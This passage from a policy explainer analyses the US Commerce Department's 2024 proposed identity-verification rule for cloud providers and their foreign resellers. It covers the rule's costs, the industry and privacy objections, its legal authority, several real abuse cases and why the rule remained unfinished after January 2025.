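Larkspur would also have had to attest that it had reviewed its CIP and updated it for new services and new threats. It would have had to collect and submit the same information from Veldhost and every other foreign reseller. A significant change, such as a merger or a new verification method, would have required a separate notice between annual filings.

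Commerce could then decide which providers to examine more closely. It could consider whether hackers were likely to use a provider's servers, whether foreigners were likely to train large AI models on them, and whether the provider had ignored earlier recommendations. If Commerce found faults in a CIP, it would set a reasonable period for fixing them. It could also review the provider's transactions under its separate power to investigate technology deals involving foreign adversaries.

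### Could Larkspur avoid the identity checks?

Larkspur could apply for an exemption if it ran what the draft called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Under this programme, it would look for signs of abuse, which the draft called "red flags", throughout the life of the account, whereas under a CIP it would mainly examine the customer's identity when the account opens. Examples of red flags include an identity document that looks altered, a sudden change in an account's activity, or a warning from the police or from a victim of identity theft.

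Larkspur would have to work out which red flags mattered for its services, look for them and decide how to respond. It could watch an account, contact the customer, suspend the service, notify the police or conclude that no response was necessary. Its board or a senior manager would have to approve the programme, and Larkspur would have to train its staff and update the programme as hackers changed their methods.

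Besides the quality of the programme, the Secretary of Commerce would consider whether Larkspur helped police investigations and whether it took part in a consortium of providers that shared information about abuse. The draft described cooperation with the police as voluntary, but a company seeking an exemption from the identity checks would have had a strong reason to cooperate.

This exemption came closest to what the large cloud companies and the presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had asked for. A well-run programme might also catch hackers a CIP would miss, such as one using an American's stolen account. But the draft set no score or minimum standard that would guarantee approval, and no deadline for a decision, so Larkspur might have had to build a CIP anyway while it waited. The Secretary could also revoke an exemption at any time.

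An exemption for Larkspur would have covered a foreign reseller such as Veldhost only if the Secretary had made a separate finding about that reseller. Without that finding, Veldhost would still have had to ask Morel for her details.

### How could Commerce cut off a reseller or a country?

Suppose investigators trace a series of break-ins to servers that Veldhost sold. The Secretary of Commerce could investigate on the department's own initiative, or after a referral from another agency or a provider such as Larkspur. The Secretary would then decide whether there were "reasonable grounds" for one of the two special measures in the 2021 order.

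The narrower measure would apply to Veldhost alone. The Secretary would have to consider how much of Veldhost's business was legitimate and whether a milder step would solve the problem. The broader measure could apply to everyone in the Netherlands if a "significant number" of people there sold servers to hackers or rented them for hacking. The draft did not define "significant number."

Either measure could have been a complete ban or a set of conditions, such as requiring Larkspur to monitor Veldhost's account. The Secretary would have chosen between them after consulting the heads of six other departments and agencies. A ban on the whole of the Netherlands would have hurt Halden even though it is French, because its Dutch supplier would have lost its American servers.

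Finally, the Secretary would issue an unclassified written determination explaining the grounds and inform two congressional committees within ten days. The draft had no procedure for Veldhost to see the evidence or reply to it before then.

The timing is confused. According to the preamble, the determination would appear in the Federal Register and take effect 30 days later. Under the regulation, the Secretary would impose the measure immediately, but no provider would have to act on it for 180 days. The measure would also expire 365 days after the determination unless the Secretary extended it. On those terms, a measure without an extension would have bound providers for only 185 days:

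365 days − 180 days = 185 days

A hacker can move to a new server within hours, so six months' public warning would have made the measure nearly useless against an individual attacker. It might have worked better against a reseller, which cannot move its customers and contracts so quickly. Larkspur could also have chosen to cut Veldhost off earlier.

### What were the penalties?

Section 7.309 would have let Commerce penalise a provider for lacking a customer identification program (CIP), not following its CIP, missing a certification, giving false information or continuing to deal with a reseller that had no proper CIP. If Larkspur kept supplying the reseller Veldhost under a $3 million contract after it should have stopped, the maximum civil penalty under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could be $6 million, twice the value of the transaction. If Larkspur failed to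 check a customer who paid $40 a month, the maximum could still be $250,000, before any adjustment for inflation.

The draft rule did not explain how to count violations. If each of 40 unchecked accounts counted separately, the maximum fine would be $10 million before adjusting for inflation. Slack, Duffy and colleagues write in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that the government uses the same penalties to enforce most of its economic sanctions, and that fines can be substantial when violations are numerous or continuing.

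A provider accused of a violation would have had 30 days to argue against a civil penalty, and the Secretary would have had another 30 days to decide. Wilful violations were crimes, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, prison. BIS expected unintentional violations to lead to civil penalties instead.

### What had BIS not decided?

The preamble contains dozens of requests for comment, and some of them could have changed the rule considerably. The most important concerned how much freedom providers would have:

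| Subject | What the draft required | What BIS asked |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Providers certify their own CIPs and supply copies on request | Should Commerce receive and approve every CIP? |
| Audits | Commerce may request an audit of a provider it assesses | Should every provider have to conduct internal or outside audits? |
| Red flags | Providers seeking an exemption look for them and choose how to respond | Should providers have to report them to the government? |
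| Methods | Providers choose how to verify customers | Should some methods, such as confirming an email address or payment, be compulsory for everyone? |
| Americans' data | No duty to delete it | Should providers have to delete it once they know that only Americans own and use an account? |

Requiring Commerce to approve every CIP before it was used would have been the largest change. Under the draft, Larkspur could write a CIP, certify it and start using it, though Commerce might find fault with it later. With prior approval, Commerce staff would have needed to examine the procedures of every American provider and perhaps of all their foreign resellers. Companies would have been more certain about what counted as a reasonable check, but new providers might have had to wait longer to serve foreigners.

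The law firm Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* noted that the proposed rule had no effective date. BIS expected to give providers a year to comply after a final rule, and they would have had the same year to bring their foreign resellers into compliance.

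## What would the rule have cost, and would it have worked?

The Commerce Department estimated that the proposed rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, but did not put a dollar value on the benefits. Industry groups replied that the cost would be much higher and that hackers would get past the identity checks. They were probably right that the checks would not stop a skilled attacker, but they said less about whether the checks would leave useful records for investigators, which was the rule's other purpose.

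### Commerce's estimate

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not know how many companies the rule would cover. For its low estimate, it counted about 25 core cloud providers and assumed that no American company resold their services. For its high estimate, it added all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, for a total of 1,837, although it thought most of them probably did not sell cloud services.

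The estimate also depends on how many customers each company would check:

| Assumption or result | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that might be affected | 25 | 1,837 |
| New accounts to check, per company per year | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cost of one check | about $39 | about $39 |
| Yearly cost of all checks | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Yearly cost of updating the written procedures | $97,440 | $72.8 million |

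BIS thought some of the 25 providers already had good enough procedures, and its low figure implies that 20 would have to do new work:

20 companies × 100 accounts × $38.94 = $77,880

1,837 companies × 1,000 accounts × $38.94 ≈ $71.5 million

Updating the procedures costs slightly more than checking customers because BIS assumed up to three updates a year, each taking a manager up to two weeks and a lawyer about three days. The rest of the total covers annual certifications, dealings with foreign resellers, and the initial work of reading the rule and writing a Customer Identification Program (CIP).

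Neither end of the range is very believable. BIS noted that four large providers dominate the market, and each surely opens more than 100 foreign accounts a year. If one opened a million, it would spend $39 million on checks by itself. A small telephone reseller, on the other hand, is unlikely to sign up 1,000 foreign cloud customers.

The $39 pays for 20 minutes of a manager's time. That might be enough to check one person's passport, but not to check a company with owners in several countries. BIS also allowed an average of 20 minutes for reporting a large AI training run. The report would have covered the customer's security breaches over the past four years, and getting that information from the customer could easily take longer than 20 minutes.

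The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members include hosting companies and domain registrars, thought BIS had also counted the wrong industry. The official category for hosting and data processing contains more than 17,000 firms. If each of them checked 1,000 accounts at BIS's price, the checks alone would cost about $660 million a year. BIS had also counted managers' and lawyers' hours but no engineering work. One coalition member estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of engineering work, costing more than $1 million, to set up a CIP.

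The coalition's comparison with banks is less convincing. It cites a survey by Fenergo, which sells compliance software, in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on a single customer review. A review that takes months presumably concerns a large company with complicated finances, and most people who rent a server don't fit that description.

BIS said it lacked the data to put a dollar value on the rule's benefits. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI came to $12.5 billion in 2023. Even at the high cost estimate, the rule would have paid for itself by preventing harm equal to about 1.4 percent of those losses. That is a small share, but BIS offered no evidence that the rule would prevent that much harm.

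### Which services should the rule cover?

BIS received 522 comments by the 29 April 2024 deadline, according to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). Many asked for a narrower definition of infrastructure as a service (IaaS).

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition argued that the draft could cover blogging platforms and folders of family photos, because their users upload material that the provider has not defined in advance. It also doubted that the exemption for domain registration would work, because registrars resell the services of the registries that run each domain ending, and many also resolve the names they sell, a service BIS wanted to cover. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked BIS to exempt public blockchain networks because no central company runs them or could check users' identities.

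Clearer wording could fix much of this. The coalition suggested covering only software that can harm other systems, and only when the customer fully controls it. This would exempt the blogs, but also proxy services, which attackers use to hide their location.

The coalition also asked for safe harbours, meaning practices that would automatically count as compliance, and these would have left little of the rule in force. Services marketed mainly to individuals and small businesses would have been exempt from the identity checks. For other services, a provider could have treated a customer as American if they signed up from a US network address, gave a US billing address or certified that they were American, which a foreign hacker could do falsely.

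Voci proposed checking only customers from countries of concern, or at least exempting those from allies and major trading partners. This would reduce the cost and the diplomatic friction, but it has a similar weakness, because a provider cannot know where a customer is really from until it has checked.

### Privacy and European law

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, supported the goal of stopping foreign hackers but thought the rule would put Americans' documents at risk. CDT (2024) pointed out that few documents prove somebody is a citizen or permanent resident. Foreign visitors can get driving licences, so providers would want passports or green cards and keep copies in case an auditor asked. CDT wanted providers to destroy these copies promptly after confirming that a customer was American.

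CDT somewhat overstates the difficulty, because the 2021 order also counted anyone located in the United States as a US person. A licence with a current US address is fairly good evidence of location, even for a foreigner. But BIS had not told providers what evidence would be enough, so a cautious company might well have demanded a passport.

Foreigners would lose more privacy, since providers would have to keep their details and access logs for at least two years after they stopped being customers. CDT considered this disproportionate because the rule covered every foreign customer, even those who posed little risk. The Global Network Initiative warned in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that governments would order companies to hand over the data and that hackers would try to steal it. A dissident who rents a server to publish banned news would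 have good reason to worry about both.

BIS could reply that banks keep similar records for longer, and that under the proposed rule providers would hold ordinary customers' files themselves. It could also have addressed some of the privacy groups' concerns by cutting the access logs or setting a shorter retention period for low-risk accounts.

European law was a harder problem. BIS wrote that it had tried to make the rule consistent with international obligations and that the information was either unprotected or exempt, but it did not say which exemption applied. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets a company process personal data to meet a legal obligation, but only one that comes from EU law or a member state's law. An American rule would not qualify, so providers would have needed another justification, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. That might have been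 enough for a name and address, but two years of access logs on a customer who was not suspected of anything would have been harder to defend.

Voci also feared a political reaction in Europe, where the rule would give governments another argument for requiring cloud providers to store and process data within the EU. Some governments already wanted this requirement, and European officials already distrusted American cloud companies because US law enforcement can demand data they hold abroad.

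### Would foreign customers leave?

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, told Commerce that the rule could work against national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers" (Friedman, 2024, *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*). Amazon also thought customers might move to less secure computers on their own premises. NetChoice, a trade group that represents Amazon and Google, also warned that the rule could help foreign competitors, The Record reported.

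Even supporters of identity checks shared some of this concern. Feldgoise and Dohmen (2024), of Georgetown's CSET, called the checks an "important and appropriate first step" but recommended against requiring reports on AI training until allies had similar rules. They expected foreign AI developers, including honest ones, to avoid American providers that would report them to the US government.

Neither the Chamber nor the Internet Infrastructure Coalition estimated how many customers would leave. The number would probably depend largely on how easily they could switch. A company that has built its business on one provider's databases and tools would need months to move, and might accept a one-off identity check instead, but somebody renting a single server can switch in an afternoon. The proposed rule would therefore have put the most pressure on small American hosting companies, which compete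 for these smaller customers and could least afford the new procedures.

According to the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, resellers also would not want to share their closely guarded customer lists with their suppliers, which might use the lists to sell to those customers directly. BIS could have addressed this by stating plainly that the reseller keeps the file and releases it only to investigators.

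### Would the rule duplicate existing powers?

The government can already obtain customer records. CDT lists subpoenas in criminal investigations, administrative subpoenas where a law provides for them, and national security letters, which the FBI uses in cases involving terrorism or espionage. Treasury can also freeze the assets of foreign hackers and forbid Americans from dealing with them. BIS nevertheless stated that its rule did not duplicate any other federal rule.

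BIS was mostly right about the identity checks. A subpoena can get only records that exist, so if a provider has only a throwaway email address on file, that is all the FBI will receive. The special measures overlap more with existing powers, because Treasury could often sanction the same foreign people and companies anyway.

Companies also argued that the checks duplicated their own work against abuse. Both trade groups preferred the draft's Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program, which could earn a provider an exemption, but they doubted that anyone could rely on it. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition noted that one of the program's warning signs was a suspicious identity document. A provider would see one only if it had asked for it, which the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary. Voci wanted Commerce to excuse providers from building a CIP while it considered their applications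 and, if they still needed one after its decision, to give them at least two years to build it.

ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* proposed reversing the rule's structure by giving companies with good security a clear and lasting exemption and imposing extra duties on those that did too little. This would cost less and target the providers that hackers prefer. But if a hacker got past a well-run provider's defences, the provider might have no reliable record of who they were.

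The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) brought cloud companies together to study how programmes under the exemption could work in practice, including through a consortium. It also consulted people with experience of KYC in finance.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

The most serious legal objection was that the AI reports would conflict with the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Under the Act, a company that provides computing or storage to the public generally cannot give the government a customer's details without legal process, such as a subpoena. The proposed rule would have required providers to send Commerce those details whenever a foreign customer trained a covered AI model. CDT, the Global Network Initiative, ITIF and the Chamber of Commerce all raised this objection, although they agreed on little else.

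The act has exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent. CDT thought neither applied, since an emergency means an imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also argued that the general powers in the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) could not override a specific privacy law.

Commerce might have answered by having providers make consent a condition of service for foreign customers. A court could reasonably question whether that consent was voluntary if the government required every American provider to demand it. Commerce could also have dropped the reports and used subpoenas, but it would first have needed to know which customers to ask about, and the reports were meant to provide that information. The identity records did not have this problem, and CDT accepted that a rule could require providers to create and keep them.

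The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also objected to the identity checks because IEEPA covers transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, but providers would have to check Americans to find out who was foreign. This argument seems weaker, since banks already screen American customers to comply with sanctions issued under IEEPA. They cannot otherwise find the people they must block.

The coalition also cited IEEPA's exemption for informational materials, which federal judges relied on in part when they stopped President Trump's ban on TikTok in 2020. The exemption would probably help a proxy service, which passes information between other people, more than a company renting out a blank server.

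The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA 2024) also warned that the rule might exceed the authority Congress had granted. Even if Commerce had the authority, a court could strike down the rule as arbitrary if the department ignored an important cost or could not support its reasoning. BIS admitted that it had no estimate of the benefits, which would have made the rule harder to defend.

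### Which AI models did Commerce mean?

BIS had proposed covering models that "could be used" in cyberattacks and had put off the technical details. Feldgoise and Dohmen thought this wording would include most recent language models, because those models can write code. CDT argued that it would even include models that only generate text or images, since the draft listed misinformation as a kind of cyberattack.

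Feldgoise and Dohmen also questioned why BIS wanted to monitor model training at all. Criminals had recently used Llama 2, which Meta had released for anyone to download, so they had no need to train their own model. If the aim was to stop cyberattacks, BIS might do better to look for dangerous uses of finished models. But providers would then have to learn what customers were asking their models to do, which is far more intrusive than counting the chips they use.

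Voci proposed a much clearer test. Providers would report a foreign customer who used a set amount of compute on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as 10²⁶ operations in three months. They would report only the amount of compute and the type of hardware, both of which they normally know.

The time limit would keep ordinary users from reaching the total after years of small jobs, but it would also exempt slower training. A customer running 25,000 H100s at 40 percent of full speed would need 116 days to reach the total and would never have to appear in a report. A six-month limit would catch this customer, but it would also catch more companies that were only running chatbots.

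The Internet Infrastructure Coalition wanted to let providers rely on customers' own statements about whether they were training a covered model. Honest developers would presumably answer truthfully, but the provider's independent records are valuable mainly when a customer's statement is false.

BSA, the software trade group, wrote that KYC for AI could "play an important role" if it focused on the most capable models. Feldgoise and Dohmen, by contrast, wanted the general identity checks first. BSA and the Chamber both asked Commerce to write separate rules for hacking and AI. Separate rules would have let the department finish whichever one was ready and kept the narrower AI proposal clear of objections to checking every foreigner who rents a server.

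### What happens when other industries check identity?

Nobody had tested the cloud rule, so the best evidence comes from industries that already have similar duties. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for other people. International standards call for these firms to identify their customers. Posing as invented customers, some with signs of corruption or links to terrorism, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails asking over 3,700 firms in 182 countries to set up a company.

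Of the firms that replied, 48 percent did not ask for proper identification and 22 percent did not ask for any. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties. When the customer offered to pay extra for secrecy, firms became much less likely to ask for certified documents.

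The exchanges ended before anybody bought a company, so some firms might still have asked for documents before a sale. The results still suggest that a rule achieves little without supervision. Many tax havens had come under international pressure to license and inspect these firms, while American states generally did not license or inspect them. This may explain the surprising difference between the two.

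The proposed rule would have had the same weakness with foreign resellers, because Commerce would have depended on the American provider, which earns money from the reseller's sales, to notice that the reseller had stopped checking customers' identities. The study also matters for American providers, because a hacker who can anonymously buy a company with genuine registration papers can present those papers even to a provider that checks them carefully.

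Research on banks suggests that identity checks achieve little overall. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?*, estimated that authorities recover about $3 billion of the roughly $3 trillion that criminals make each year, or 0.1 percent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, about a hundred times what the authorities recover. These figures are rough because criminal income is hard to measure, and the recovery figure leaves out any crimes the controls deterred.

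Investigators use the information banks collect. In *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 percent had used banks' reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The survey does not show how many cases the reports solved, but it suggests that a system can help the police even if it recovers very little criminal money.

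### Buying American cloud service through an intermediary

Several documented cases show what the rule's separate duties might have caught.

Reuters reported in August 2024 that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought access to restricted American technology or cloud services, according to public tender documents. Four named Amazon's cloud, which they reached through Chinese intermediaries. Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an Amazon account with access to Nvidia's restricted A100 and H100 chips. Renting the chips this way did not in itself break US export rules.

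Only the duty on foreign resellers fits this case. It would have required the intermediary to record the university's name and owners, and Amazon to list the intermediary among its resellers. If the intermediary held its account with a foreign subsidiary of Amazon that used its own data centre abroad, these duties might not have applied. The AI reports would not have helped, because training with 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $350 million in 2023, about 12,500 times what the university spent.

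The government also would not have found out about the purchase automatically under the rule. Officials would have learned the university's name only if they had a reason to ask for the intermediary's records.

Reuters also reported that Sichuan University, which was on the Commerce Department's Entity List, had bought access to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud through a Chinese supplier. The proposed rule probably would not have covered this purchase, because a customer who sends questions to a finished model is not installing software of their own choosing.

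In August 2023 the security company Halcyon described a hosting company called Cloudzy that accepted cryptocurrency and let its customers remain anonymous. Halcyon found that criminals and hackers linked to several governments had used Cloudzy's servers in attacks. Cloudzy was registered in the United States, but Halcyon concluded that it almost certainly operated from Tehran. Halcyon estimated that about half of Cloudzy's business might be malicious, while Cloudzy's chief executive told Reuters the figure was about 2 percent.

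As an American company, Cloudzy would have had to run its own CIP. It could hardly have met the identity requirements while selling servers to anonymous foreigners, and BIS could have fined it for having no programme. Any American provider that rented servers to Cloudzy would also have had to identify its beneficial owners, which might have revealed the connection to Iran. The case supports the rule because the problem was that Cloudzy chose not to ask who its customers were. But a company willing to evade sanctions might also be willing to file a false certification, so Commerce would have needed to inspect the company.

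In May 2025 the Treasury Department sanctioned Funnull, a company based in the Philippines that bought network addresses in bulk from large cloud companies and sold them to people running fake investment websites. Treasury linked it to more than $200 million in losses reported by American victims. The security company Silent Push had earlier found it using more than 1,200 addresses from Amazon and nearly 200 from Microsoft. Amazon told the journalist Brian Krebs that Funnull obtained its servers by fraud and never paid for them.

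The proposed rule was designed to catch foreign resellers that serve criminals, as Funnull did. Identity checks before opening accounts would have made it harder for Funnull to open new ones whenever Amazon closed the old ones, though Funnull had already deceived providers. The Secretary could also have used a special measure to ban American providers from serving Funnull, but Treasury's sanctions had much the same effect and relied on the same national emergency over cyberattacks as the proposed rule. The identity checks would therefore have added more than the special measure in this case.

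### Stopping an attack or tracing it afterwards

Commerce wanted the rule to improve both "detection and prevention" of foreign cyberattacks, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). Most of the evidence against the rule concerns prevention.

An identity check at sign-up cannot stop attackers who use someone else's existing account. ITIF gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who used victims' own valid accounts to enter the networks of American infrastructure companies and stayed in some of them for at least five years. A better identity check at a cloud company would not have kept them out. Other hackers can use stolen identities to pass as Americans, as NSTAC warned in 2023.

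The records would not help much during an attack either. Voci cites the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that intruders in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes, and in the fastest case about two minutes, to move from the first computer they broke into to others on the same network. By the time an investigator asks a provider for a customer's file, the intruder will nearly always have done this.

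The checks might still make repeated attacks more expensive. A criminal who goes through a hundred servers a month would need a steady supply of convincing identities, whereas today a new email address and a stolen card might be enough. This would matter most to people running cheap, large-scale fraud, while a government intelligence service can buy or steal as many identities as it needs.

Customer records can help investigators after an attack even if the names in them are false. If the same payment card or network address appears under ten names, investigators can connect the accounts and look for other victims. They may also find a mistake by the attacker, such as a single login from home. CDT opposed keeping so much data but accepted that the purpose was to help prosecute foreign hackers.

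How far such a trail leads depends on where the attacker's other servers are. Attackers usually connect through at least one intermediate computer, so the log at one provider may only point to a server at another. If the second provider is American, the rule would have required it to have a file too. If it is abroad, BIS had no power over it, as Feldgoise and Dohmen point out, and the trail might end there unless that country had similar rules.

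Commerce could have estimated the value of these records before proposing the rule by having the FBI count how many of its recent investigations had stalled because an American provider or its reseller did not know who the customer was. BIS's analysis of the rule's benefits contains no such figure.

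## Why was the rule not finished after January 2025?

The Commerce Department does not appear to have explained why it left the rule unfinished. At the end of 2024 it still planned to issue a final version. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that called for the AI training reports but kept his own 2021 order, which calls for the identity checks. Since then the rule has not appeared in published accounts of the regulations Commerce is working on, although there is no sign that the department formally withdrew it.

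### The last months under Biden

BIS had 522 comments to consider when the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. Commerce planned to publish the final rule in December 2024, according to *In-Transit Shipments, Import Restrictions, Export Controls Among New Rules on DOC Docket*, a summary of the department's mid-2024 regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Federal agencies normally publish these agendas twice a year, listing the regulations they are working on and when they expect to issue them.

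The schedule was tight. The White House had taken 156 days to review the draft. If the final version had taken as long, BIS would have had to finish writing it by 28 July to publish it before the end of the year. That would have left BIS three months to answer objections about cost, privacy, European law and the department's legal authority.

BIS missed the date. The autumn agenda still listed the rule at the "final rule stage", according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (30 December 2024). Agencies use this label when they plan to publish a final rule next, so it is evidence that BIS intended to issue the rule, but not that the text was finished. It is unclear whether BIS ever sent a final version to the White House for review. Export Compliance Daily reported that BIS had sent a new export rule on AI chips for review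 in early December, but mentioned no such step for the cloud rule.

BIS issued at least three other rules in January 2025, covering AI chips, due diligence in the chip industry and biotechnology equipment, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*. All three were interim final rules, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. Commerce could not easily do this with the cloud rule, because Trump's 2021 order required it to propose the regulations first. BIS may have spent its last weeks under Biden on the export rules it could finish.

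### What Trump revoked and what he kept

On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including Executive Order 14110 on AI. The proposed rule had rested on both that order and Trump's own Executive Order 13984 of 2021, as CDT noted. The revocation therefore affected some parts of the draft more than others:

| Part of the draft | Order behind it | Position since January 2025 |
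|---|---|---|
| Providers check their foreign customers | Trump's 2021 order, section 1 | The order stands |
| The Secretary can restrict a foreign reseller or country | Trump's 2021 order, section 2 | The order stands, but the power depends on final identity rules |
| Foreign resellers check their own customers | Mainly Biden's order, section 4.2(d) | The explicit instruction has gone |
| Providers report large AI training runs | Biden's order, section 4.2(c) | The instruction has gone |

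The loss of the instruction on resellers could matter significantly. Trump's order lets the Secretary ban a reseller that serves hackers, but its identity checks concern the foreigner who opens an account with an American provider. On a narrow reading, Larkspur, the invented American provider, would have to check its Dutch reseller Veldhost, but nobody would have to check Veldhost's customer, Halden. Commerce could argue for a broader reading, since Trump cited foreign resellers as one reason for the order. It would probably need to win that argument for the rule to cover cases like Shenzhen University's, which bought Amazon's services through an intermediary.

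The evidence that Trump's 2021 order still stands comes mainly from notices about the cyber emergency that supports it. A national emergency lapses after a year unless the president continues it. *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Trump, 2025) renewed this one in March 2025 and listed the orders that Trump and earlier presidents had issued under it. The list has "revoked by Executive Order 14148" after Biden's AI order but nothing after the 2021 order. Trump's March 2026 notice (Federal Register, 2026) again lists the 2021 order and records only the AI order as revoked. Trump also amended two other cybersecurity orders in June 2025, but not this one.

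These notices renew the emergency but do not determine whether each order is valid. An executive order normally remains in force until a president revokes it or it loses its legal basis, and neither seems to have happened. The next renewal is due by 1 April 2027. If the president let the emergency lapse, Commerce would lose the IEEPA powers it needs for the identity checks.

Commerce can still leave the rule unfinished without openly defying the 2021 order. Trump set the Secretary a deadline for proposing regulations, which Commerce missed by two and a half years, but he set none for a final rule. Companies and members of the public normally can't sue to make an agency carry out an executive order, so in practice only the president could insist that Commerce finish the rule.

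### A rule missing from the agenda

The second Trump administration published its first regulatory agenda on 4 September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Trump Administration Releases First Unified Agenda, Listing Upcoming Regulations*. The cloud rule does not appear in Export Compliance Daily's list of BIS's proposed, final and completed rules from that agenda, or among the upcoming, completed and withdrawn rules in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports, Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket*.

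Neither summary covered "long-term actions", which are rules an agency is still developing but does not expect to act on within 12 months, so BIS might have moved the rule to that category. Oddly, the September list omitted this rule, which Trump himself had called for in 2021, but still included BIS's proposal for reports from AI developers, which Biden's revoked order had prompted.

The government released its next agenda on 3 July 2026 and seems to have planned only one for the year, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the trade-related entries, which this time included long-term actions, again did not mention the cloud rule. The firm does not list every Commerce regulation, so the omission does not prove that the rule was missing from the agenda. But the firm included the rule in 2024 and would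 probably have included it again if it had found it.

| Agenda | What published summaries show |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Final rule expected in December 2024 |
| Autumn 2024 | At the final rule stage |
| Spring 2025, released in September | Missing from the proposed, final, completed and withdrawn rules; long-term actions not covered |
| 2026, released in July | Missing from one firm's list of active, long-term, completed and withdrawn trade rules |

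An agency can remove a rule from the agenda without abandoning it. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also keeps an "inactive list" of rules that agencies want more time to review, where a rule's title and identification number are preserved for "possible future use". If BIS put the cloud rule (0694-AJ35) on this list, that would explain its absence from the agenda, but it is not clear whether BIS did so.

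The summaries of the 2025 and 2026 agendas list no withdrawal of the cloud rule, and a formal withdrawal would normally leave some trace. The 2026 agenda recorded the withdrawal of several other proposals, including one to control exports of brain-computer interfaces. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's website showed that Commerce had withdrawn a different draft rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world.

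Anyone searching the agendas for "cloud" may find another rule that is easy to confuse with this one. BIS has considered restricting cloud services from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries such as China. That rule would protect Americans from risky foreign suppliers, whereas the 2024 proposal was about foreigners who rent American servers.

The agenda is not binding. Agencies may miss their own dates, drop rules they have listed or issue rules they have not listed, according to the Regulatory Information Service Center's *Introduction to the Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2026). Commerce could still finish the cloud rule without first listing it in an agenda.

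### Possible explanations

Trump's revocation of Biden's order is enough to explain why Commerce did not finish the AI reporting requirement. Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which directed officials to review agency actions taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that hindered American dominance in AI. The reporting requirement was an obvious candidate because it might drive foreign AI developers away from American clouds.

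The revocation also meant that officials who wanted to keep the identity checks could not simply publish the 2024 text. BIS had written references to AI training into other parts of the draft, such as the annual certification form, and officials would have had to remove them first.

A general freeze on regulations after the inauguration probably explains some of the early delay. The Reason Foundation's *First look at the Trump administration's transportation regulatory agenda* mentions this freeze. Under it, agencies could not issue new rules until a Trump appointee had reviewed them. But the freeze cannot explain nearly two years of inaction, because BIS was able to issue a major new restriction in autumn 2025. That interim final rule extended export restrictions to many subsidiaries of companies on two government lists. It is also evidence against staff shortages as a full explanation.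 BIS may have had too few people to work on everything, but there is no documented link between staffing and the cloud rule.

Trump's deregulation drive may have made the rule less attractive, although Commerce would have had a good case for exempting it. Executive Order 14192, which he signed on 31 January 2025, requires agencies to identify at least ten existing regulations to eliminate for each new one. It also limits the total cost of new regulations, and BIS had estimated that the cloud rule might cost companies up to $171.7 million a year. But the order exempts regulations with a national security function, and the cloud rule rests on a national emergency.

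Industry opposition is well documented, but there is little evidence of how it affected the rule. SIIA, a trade group for software and information companies, supported the fight against cyber threats but told BIS that the draft had legal inconsistencies, overly broad definitions and burdensome requirements. Biden's BIS had received such objections by the end of April 2024 and still planned a final rule for the rest of that year. The objections may have had more influence on the next administration, which wanted fewer regulations, but nobody has shown that they changed its mind.

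The evidence that BIS preferred export controls is stronger. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026 lists three BIS actions: new export rules for AI that would replace Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, a process for copper tariffs, and looser controls on drones. The statement describes only the department's top priorities, so it does not prove that BIS had stopped work on anything else.

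Export controls could replace some of the AI reports, because both concern foreigners who train powerful models on American technology. They are a poor substitute for the identity checks, because a hacker who rents a $40 server for a week is not using the kind of chip they cover. The most likely reason the identity checks were not finished is that neither administration considered them urgent enough. Biden's officials took three years to propose them, and Trump's officials have shown no public interest in finishing them since he returned to office.

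### What it would take to finish the rule

Commerce could finalize the identity checks without a new executive order or law, and probably without a new proposal. A proposed rule has no general expiry date, and an agency may change it before making it final if the public could reasonably have foreseen the changes (courts call this the "logical outgrowth" test).

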